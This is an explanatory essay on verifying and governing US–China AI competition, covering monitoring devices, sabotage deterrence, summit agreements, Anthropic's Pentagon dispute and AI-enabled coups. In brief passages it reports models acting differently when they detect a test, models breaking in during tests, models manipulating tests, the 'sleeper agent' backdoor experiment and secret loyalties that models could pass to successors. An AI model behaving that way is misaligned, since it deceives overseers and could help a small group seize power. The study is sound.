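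Neither side will trust a monitoring device that the other has built. The rival will suspect a back door if the owner's country makes it, and the owner will fear espionage if the rival does. Nuclear arms control researchers suggest that the two sides build a batch of identical devices together, then each pick some at random to take apart and others to use. A 2025 report by James Petrie and colleagues on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees described a device for AI. A secure processor in a tamper-proof case would sit beside each chip, check what the chip was about to do and block anything that broke the agreed rules. Nobody yet knows how to make a case that a state with unlimited time and physical possession of the chip could not open.

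*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a review by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work: security features inside the chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device, and three methods that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat all six. If each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a given violation, and the chances were independent, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time (0.5⁶). That figure is only an illustration, and a state that controls its own companies could probably defeat several methods at once. Baker and colleagues say that many of the tools do not exist yet or remain untested against a serious adversary.

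### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside frontier AI companies, as one part of a plan to slow or "pace" AI development. Such evaluators could see things that satellites and chip registers would not detect: unreleased models used internally, how much of the company's research is done by AI systems, whether managers ignore warnings, and whether safety staff have the resources they were promised.

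Evaluators working inside an AI company would miss whatever it kept from them, and they might come to identify with its staff. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. The larger problem is that an evaluator at Anthropic knows nothing about a secret laboratory run by the American armed forces, let alone one in China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writes that evaluators inside companies "solve the problem inside the lab, not between strategic rivals".

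Evaluators' nationality would affect how much they could reassure a rival government. Beijing has little reason to believe an American evaluator who says that OpenAI is complying with a US–China agreement. It would find a Chinese evaluator more convincing, but Washington does not let China buy the best American chips and would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials watch engineers use them. ABACC, the Brazilian–Argentine nuclear inspection agency, avoids the problem of nationality by having each country inspect the other, but its inspectors measure uranium and do not need to understand how a centrifuge works. The United States and China might accept evaluators from countries they both tolerate, if those countries had enough experts and neither power doubted whom the evaluators would report to.

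### Threats to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that any country that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the great powers' position, and they doubt that these powers need a treaty to hold back.

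The sabotage would start with spying and could escalate to secret cyberattacks on a training run, then to open attacks on power and cooling equipment, and finally to missile strikes on the data centre. The three authors want governments to say in advance what would provoke each step, and to build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. In Kydd's model, the threat lowers T, the payoff from arming while the other side holds back. The threat requires no inspectors or signed agreement, which makes it attractive to governments that expect treaties to fail.

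Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, but the AI projects that MAIM threatens to attack may look like ordinary business. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, called this an observability problem in a 2025 article for the magazine AI Frontiers. Rivals would probably watch chips, electricity and buildings, so they could miss a software breakthrough that let a project succeed with a smaller cluster. They could also wrongly conclude that a breakthrough had happened. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that security at AI companies is weak and that spies can learn a lot from inside them. If so, deterrence would become less stable as these companies improved their security, which they need to do to keep criminals away from their models.

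Even a small monthly risk of a false alarm becomes large over several years. If a government had a 2 per cent chance each month of wrongly concluding that its rival was about to break away, the chance of at least one such mistake over five years would be about 70 per cent (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). The 2 per cent figure is invented, but Rendall and colleagues' warning about attacks made out of fear applies fully to a policy under which governments prepare such attacks.

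Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. A malicious program called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. An AI developer can restore a damaged training run from a saved copy of the weights. Destroying the data centres would delay the owner much longer, but that would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. A rival that doubts anyone would launch such an attack may not be deterred.

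MAIM also makes inspection harder to accept, because a government that said it was ready to strike data centres would give its rival a strong reason to keep inspectors out of them. A visit to confirm the number of chips in a data centre would also reveal where its cooling pipes were, which could help an attacker. Iran's officials already suspect that inspectors want to return to bombed sites to measure the damage.

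### Where the US–China talks stand

American and Chinese officials have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of accidents, but they have not agreed to limit or inspect anything. Their clearest earlier commitment dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. An official meeting on AI in Geneva that year had stalled. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) concluded from that meeting that delegations need technical experts as well as senior officials. They recommended limiting the talks to a modest exchange of good practice on shared dangers and leaving out chip controls.

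Neither the US nor the Chinese government wants to be seen slowing down alone. On 8 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress (2026). In CBS News's *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, said that China's government also rejects a slowdown, which it sees as an American attempt to assert dominance. China's foreign ministry had just objected to Amodei's wish to keep democracies ahead of autocracies. If both governments mean what they say, their position is close to the one in Kydd's table where each side would arm because it expects the other to.

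Later that month Trump received Xi at the White House. According to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), in the American account the two countries would set up a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet again by November. (The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "AI".) The Chinese account was vaguer: the two countries could continue their dialogue, and AI must stay under human control. Lonergan points out that the arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement, and treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other, rather than as arms control.

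An incident channel could still prevent a war that neither side wanted. If an AI agent broke into a foreign network by accident, a quick call might persuade the victim to wait, but the caller would have to know what happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and then agree on when to tell each other. He suggested unauthorised access by an autonomous agent as one trigger. After Chernobyl, governments could define a reportable accident by radiation crossing a border, which instruments can measure, but the other side has no comparable way to detect an AI intrusion that a company hides or has not noticed.

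Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military operation that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough, for example whether a general could approve a computer's list of targets in ten seconds.

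No inspector could check from outside a promise that drones will wait for a human order, because a software change would let the same drone act without one. The promise may still be worth having. Both armies have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, so neither gives up much by keeping the promise, and it gives officers who oppose automation an argument at home. But because the promise is easy to keep, it is weak evidence that either government would accept a limit it disliked.

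The warmth between the two presidents is also a weak basis for an agreement. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but Trump has only two years left in office. They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Red lines proposed by American and Chinese experts

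Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai offered more detailed terms. Each wrote a national perspective for Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both had taken part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* described their recommendations.

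Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or other strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and that power, finance and healthcare should also be protected. He wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because each country could otherwise use the phrase for a different degree of automation. He also called for a military hotline for AI incidents.

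These proposals require very little intrusion. They govern what armies do with AI and leave companies free to train whatever they like, so nobody has to open a data centre to inspectors. However, a breach would usually come to light only after an attack, and investigators might not be able to tell whether a person had ordered it. The proposals would not address a rival's growing lead or a loss of control over AI inside a laboratory. Tsinghua University's security centre, CISS, notes that nuclear weapons are so sensitive that mutual transparency about them will be hard to achieve soon.

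A hotline is also useful only if officials answer it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that in February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon that had flown over the United States. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak until the leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. Automated cyberattacks could do their damage in minutes. The two governments could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance on a standard message that junior officers may send, saying only that an operation was unauthorised or still under investigation. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

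### Agreeing on when to brake

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants a pact that covers AI development itself. She assumes the two countries will never trust each other and will not agree on privacy, censorship or military use. But neither gains from AI that copies itself, escapes oversight or helps someone cause a biological catastrophe, so she would base the pact on their shared interest in preventing these outcomes.

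She proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. When these signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop until safeguards caught up. The signs she suggests include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be likely enough to be discovered, and the consequences serious enough, that governments are better off keeping the pact.

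A conditional brake, which applies only if agreed warning signs appear, has an advantage over a fixed limit because governments can sign it while they still disagree about how dangerous AI will become. A government that thinks the signs will never appear expects to give up nothing by signing. But some signs would be much harder for a rival to observe than others. Outsiders might notice a jump in computing power from chip counts and electricity use. Only the company or someone inside it could tell them how much of its research is automated, and companies can define that share in many ways.

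An agreement to stop development when models show warning signs would restrict the leading country first. If American models are several months ahead, they will probably show those signs several months before Chinese ones do. American companies would then have to stop while Chinese ones kept going, unless a warning in either country stopped both. But a joint stop would preserve the American lead. The Soviet Union objected to proposed nuclear controls on those grounds in 1946, and Chinese officials have the same suspicion about AI controls now. Sharing safety methods, or the benefits of existing models, might make a joint stop easier for Beijing to accept, though American officials would object to giving a rival anything it could use to catch up.

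The control of money laundering, Wagman's former field, offers a partial precedent. She chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards in that field and includes both the United States and China. Its members examine one another's laws and banks and publish lists of countries with weak controls. Foreign banks then treat business from those countries more cautiously. No treaty compels anyone to obey, but many governments have changed their laws to get off a list. The pressure works best on countries that need access to foreign banks. The United States and China, the two countries for which an AI pact would matter most, are also the best able to ignore such a list.

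Some specialists propose steps short of a pact. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the dangers at home for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, doubts that a coordinated slowdown is the right way to engage China. She would start with shared advice on cybersecurity and low-level technical talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent has said he expects the official dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release.

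Parallel effort requires no inspectors and exposes no secrets, and it would help with accidents that each country already has reason to prevent. It does not help a government that would like to slow down but fears its rival would not. For that government, talks between technicians are useful mainly if they lead to tools that both sides have tried. In a joint test, American and Chinese engineers could each try to cheat the other's monitoring equipment at a small, unimportant data centre. This would expose few secrets and show whether the methods work against people trying to defeat them.

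## Whether the overseeing governments are trusted

A government that can inspect foreign data centres, withhold chips or keep the strongest AI models for itself has power over other countries, and perhaps over its own citizens. People who argue for watching distrusted governments more closely assume that the overseeing governments will not abuse this power. In debates about AI, they usually defend this assumption by arguing that a dangerous technology is safer with democracies than with dictatorships.

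### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic's chief executive has given this argument a wide audience. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI development but wanted democracies to stay ahead of China while they slowed. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), published four months earlier, makes a longer case for that lead. Together, the two works make five claims.

- Somebody will build far more powerful AI, because no government can get all the others to stop.
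- The leading country will gain military power and set rules that others have to follow.
- An authoritarian government would misuse that power more than a democratic one.
- A comfortable lead gives developers time to make AI safe, whereas developers running neck and neck cut corners.
- Democracies can keep such a lead, mainly by withholding chips.

Nobody can currently get every country to stop developing AI. The American and Chinese governments have both rejected a slowdown, and in November Amodei (2026) called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But the claim that stopping is infeasible is partly self-fulfilling, because a government that hears its rival will never stop has less reason to offer to stop.

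Amodei fears that a Chinese lead in AI would let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals and trained crews to field drones. China already makes most of the world's small civilian drones, so the quality of each side's models might not decide a drone war.

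The military claim is more convincing for hacking. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese developer had been first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. Chinese officials can raise the same concern about the United States, since an American company did build such a model first and chose who could use it.

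The claim about misuse is strongest for a government's treatment of its own citizens. Dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the rest, and Anthropic argues that AI could do much of this work. The Chinese authorities already use facial recognition and monitor communications in Xinjiang, a region with a large Muslim minority. It is less clear that a democracy with a large lead in AI would treat foreigners well, and the nuclear record provides little evidence either way.

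Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 for an American lead in AI. He says he believes in democracy because he does not know which values are right, and a free society lets people with different values live together. His argument works only if the leading country stays free after AI has made its government much more powerful.

Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take less care. It says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When an American government body tested a DeepSeek model with a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are reasonable evidence of weak safeguards against misuse, although the DeepSeek model dates from May 2025. They do not measure how well developers in either country keep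 control of their systems.

Shultz (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. He also disputes Amodei's statement that American companies are "carefully preventing" such a loss of control. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during tests support his second objection.

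Amodei would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead allows. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind, the average lag Epoch AI found for recent years, and American companies halve their speed while Chinese developers maintain theirs. The lead then shrinks by half a month each month and is gone after 14 months, and the Americans have gained seven months for safety work. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, and Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. His plan therefore requires a much larger lead than the recent average, or a slowdown in China as well.

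Anthropic relies mainly on export controls to get that lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, told the Senate that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most significant factor the United States could control. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they are short of chips, so it has a commercial reason to say this.

A larger American lead could also provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Bauschard warns that the lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI.

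### China's reply and the fear of any single holder

China's foreign ministry responded two days after Amodei's September essay appeared. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

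Both were reacting to specific proposals. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Guo's call for cooperation does not address the charge that China's government uses AI to repress its people. But it is fair to object that the plan calls for China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep its AI industry behind. The Soviet Union made a similar objection to the Baruch Plan.

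Chinese officials also see American AI as a threat. That weekend the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, accused hostile forces of using AI to wage a propaganda war against China. He said that Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were serving as weapons, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*. Chen is hardly a neutral source, since his ministry runs a large part of China's own surveillance, though an American intelligence chief wouldn't be neutral either.

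Other critics do not want any country or company to hold the lead. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that everyone should have cheap and open access to the most advanced AI and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. In the post, which Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he imagines a future where a few companies keep the best systems and everyone else has weak ones. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has named excessive power in the hands of one person or company as one of two major risks from AI, alongside loss of control.

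Liu's remedy would remove the need to trust a single holder, but people would instead have to trust everyone else with models that no one could withdraw. A lead shared by the United States and China would avoid that problem, but, as Kumari notes, it would let the two countries set rules for others that had no say in them.

### What the public thinks

In the first half of 2025, Pew, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries how far they trusted the United States, China, the European Union (EU) and their own government to regulate AI effectively. They could answer "a lot", "some", "not too much" or "not at all". Pew counted the first two answers as trust, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). IT-Online reports that the sample was 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus 3,605 and 5,023 Americans in two separate surveys.

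Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives these results.

| Regulator | Trust it | Do not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The figures are medians across countries, so Greece counts for as much as India. They also leave out large differences. The National (2025) reported that people in Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria were more likely to trust China than the United States. In 19 countries, younger adults trusted China more than older adults did.

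*Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that, across the countries surveyed, a median of 55 per cent of people trusted their own country to regulate AI. Trust was highest in India, at 89 per cent, and lowest in Greece, at 22 per cent. In the United States, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted their government to do so.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, against an average of 54 per cent. Pew used a different question and list of countries, so the two sets of figures cannot be used to tell whether trust fell.

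Answers like these are weak evidence of how trustworthy a government is. In India only 14 per cent of adults had heard a lot about AI, which means few of the 89 per cent can have been judging their government's record on it. People who liked a foreign power were also more likely to trust it with AI. The gap between Republicans and Democrats may have depended more on who was president than on what American regulators had done.

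Pew also asked about effective regulation, which mostly concerns a government's competence and its rules for companies. A respondent could think China's government is very good at controlling Chinese companies and still fear what it would do with their models. Pew did not ask whether the United States or China would hold back when it could gain by going ahead, which another government would need to know.

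The surveys are more useful for judging whether people would accept an overseer. An inspection agency that seemed to be controlled by the US or Chinese government would face distrust in most of these countries. The EU might face less distrust, although one reason people trust it may be that it has few of the leading AI companies and so has less to gain from bending the rules.

### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

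Amodei has doubts about democracies too. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) that it was "deeply unclear" whether our political systems were mature enough to wield the power of AI. He argued that democracies should use AI for their defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. Within weeks, his company and the US Defense Department were publicly disputing where to draw that line.

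The Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts, which would have removed both limits.

Defense officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in using weapons without human involvement. They said the law already governed both, and that no company should be able to dictate how the military operates. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed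 picture of almost anyone's life.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies, or to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work. Amodei said the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated Anthropic as a danger to it.

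Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the label. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

In March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the label applied under one of those laws. She found it likely that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She noted that the department could have stopped using Claude if it only wanted to avoid Anthropic's terms.

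On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label under the other law while it heard the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm, but considered it mainly financial and gave more weight to the military's control over its AI suppliers during a war. Both rulings were provisional, so neither decided whether the label was lawful.

The case offers some support for trusting democracies. An American company refused its own country's armed forces, published its reasons and won a court order within a month, which is very hard to imagine in China. But if Judge Lin was right, the American government also used a power meant to guard against sabotage to punish a critic. Companies with less money than Anthropic might have given in.

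The department has a good point about who should decide, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a company that forbids mass surveillance this year could allow it next year. Congress could settle this by writing the limits into law. Shultz also thinks Anthropic's limit on weapons is weak, because having a person fire the weapon makes little difference after AI tools have supplied the intelligence.

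Anthropic kept helping the government with some security work. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations mentioned reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, for offensive cyber operations.

### How a small group could seize power

Anthropic feared that an elected government would overstep its powers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar considered a worse case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could let one person or a small group take over a country, even an established democracy.

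Seizing power has always required many people to go along with it. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

Suppose a plot needs ten military units, and each has an 80 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all ten obey only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). If AI systems that always obey could replace the units, the plotter would no longer face this obstacle. (The figures are invented, and real units watch one another, so refusal can spread.)

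Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could have military and government AI systems built to obey him even when he breaks the law. Somebody at an AI company could train a model with a secret loyalty, which the model could pass on when it helped build its successors. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems that are extremely good at hacking, strategy or weapons design, and use them before anyone could respond.

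Some experimental evidence suggests that secret loyalties in AI models could survive safety training. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it themselves, so the experiment does not show that anyone has done this in secret. Responding to a stated year is also far simpler than being loyal to a person.

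The rest of the argument is a forecast, since it requires AI systems to run a large part of an army or police force, which they do not do now. Officers would have many chances to object while the systems were being introduced. A plotter would also need to be sure the AI would obey, which developers cannot yet guarantee even for ordinary purposes.

But if the argument is even partly right, it complicates the case for a democratic lead. The secrecy and tight central control that help prevent a rival from stealing a model also help someone plotting a coup keep it from everyone else at home. A larger lead over foreign developers would leave fewer people abroad able to resist. Davidson and his co-authors therefore advise against merging a country's AI companies into one national project unless other dangers make it necessary. They also recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and setting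 rules that make them refuse to help with a coup.

### What would make an overseer trustworthy

In September Trump said the only safeguard AI needed was a strong and smart president, TVN24 reported. People who doubt this president, or the next one, need a reason for confidence that does not depend on who holds the office. Courts, legislatures, outside auditors and foreign inspectors could each provide one, though they would reassure different people.

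Courts can stop a government from breaking its own laws, as Judge Lin did for a time, but they do little for foreigners abroad, who have few rights in those courts. Legislatures can set limits that a president cannot cancel alone. Such limits would also help other governments, which saw Trump leave the 2015 Iran deal on his own authority. But lawmakers cannot limit work they do not know about, as with Attlee's bomb programme.

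Outside auditors can report on systems that judges and lawmakers cannot examine, but they need access that nobody can withdraw when their findings are unwelcome. The most effective way for a government to win its rivals' trust would be to accept the inspections it demands of them, because it would then share the burden and they could see for themselves what it was doing.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026), but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

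| Check on the overseer | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| Courts | No duty that a judge could enforce |
| Legislature | No role for Congress, which did not vote on it |
| Outside auditors | Auditors for the companies |
| The same inspections | No access for foreign inspectors |

The accord's strongest provisions are those on auditors. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has begun working with. Good auditors might find a secret loyalty in a model or a breach of a company's own safety rules. But the accord mainly oversees companies, while Chinese officials, and Americans who fear surveillance or a coup, have doubts about the government.

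Even Amodei, one of the signatories, said in November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). He proposed a law under which the government, or auditors it approved, would test the most capable models. The authorities could stop a company from training or using a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only through a clear procedure (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). States could pass stricter rules in many areas, and companies that followed the law would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

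A clear procedure matters because officials could also use a power to block models to punish the companies that make them. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models with a letter it did not publish. A law that required officials to give reasons and let companies appeal would make such an order easier to check. But it would constrain only the government's dealings with companies, so Congress would need separate rules for surveillance and military use.

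Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which makes a law more likely, though Trump could veto it. Some Democrats want to go further than Amodei. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to Amodei's proposal by saying "Laws are better" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

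China would do worse on most of these tests. Its courts answer to the Communist Party, and its chief justice publicly rejected judicial independence in 2017 as a false Western ideal. Its legislature has never voted down a government bill. China has binding rules for AI companies, some of them stricter than American ones, but these give the government more control without limiting its own actions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently.

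Neither government has agreed to let the other's inspectors, or anyone else's, into its data centres. The United States did make such an offer for its nuclear plants in December 1967, during the NPT negotiations. West Germany and others had complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not America's, so President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American plants to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. Inspectors could learn little about American bombs from these plants, and the agency has made little use of the offer, to save money. But the offer removed one reason for other countries to refuse inspection, and it placed little burden on the United States.
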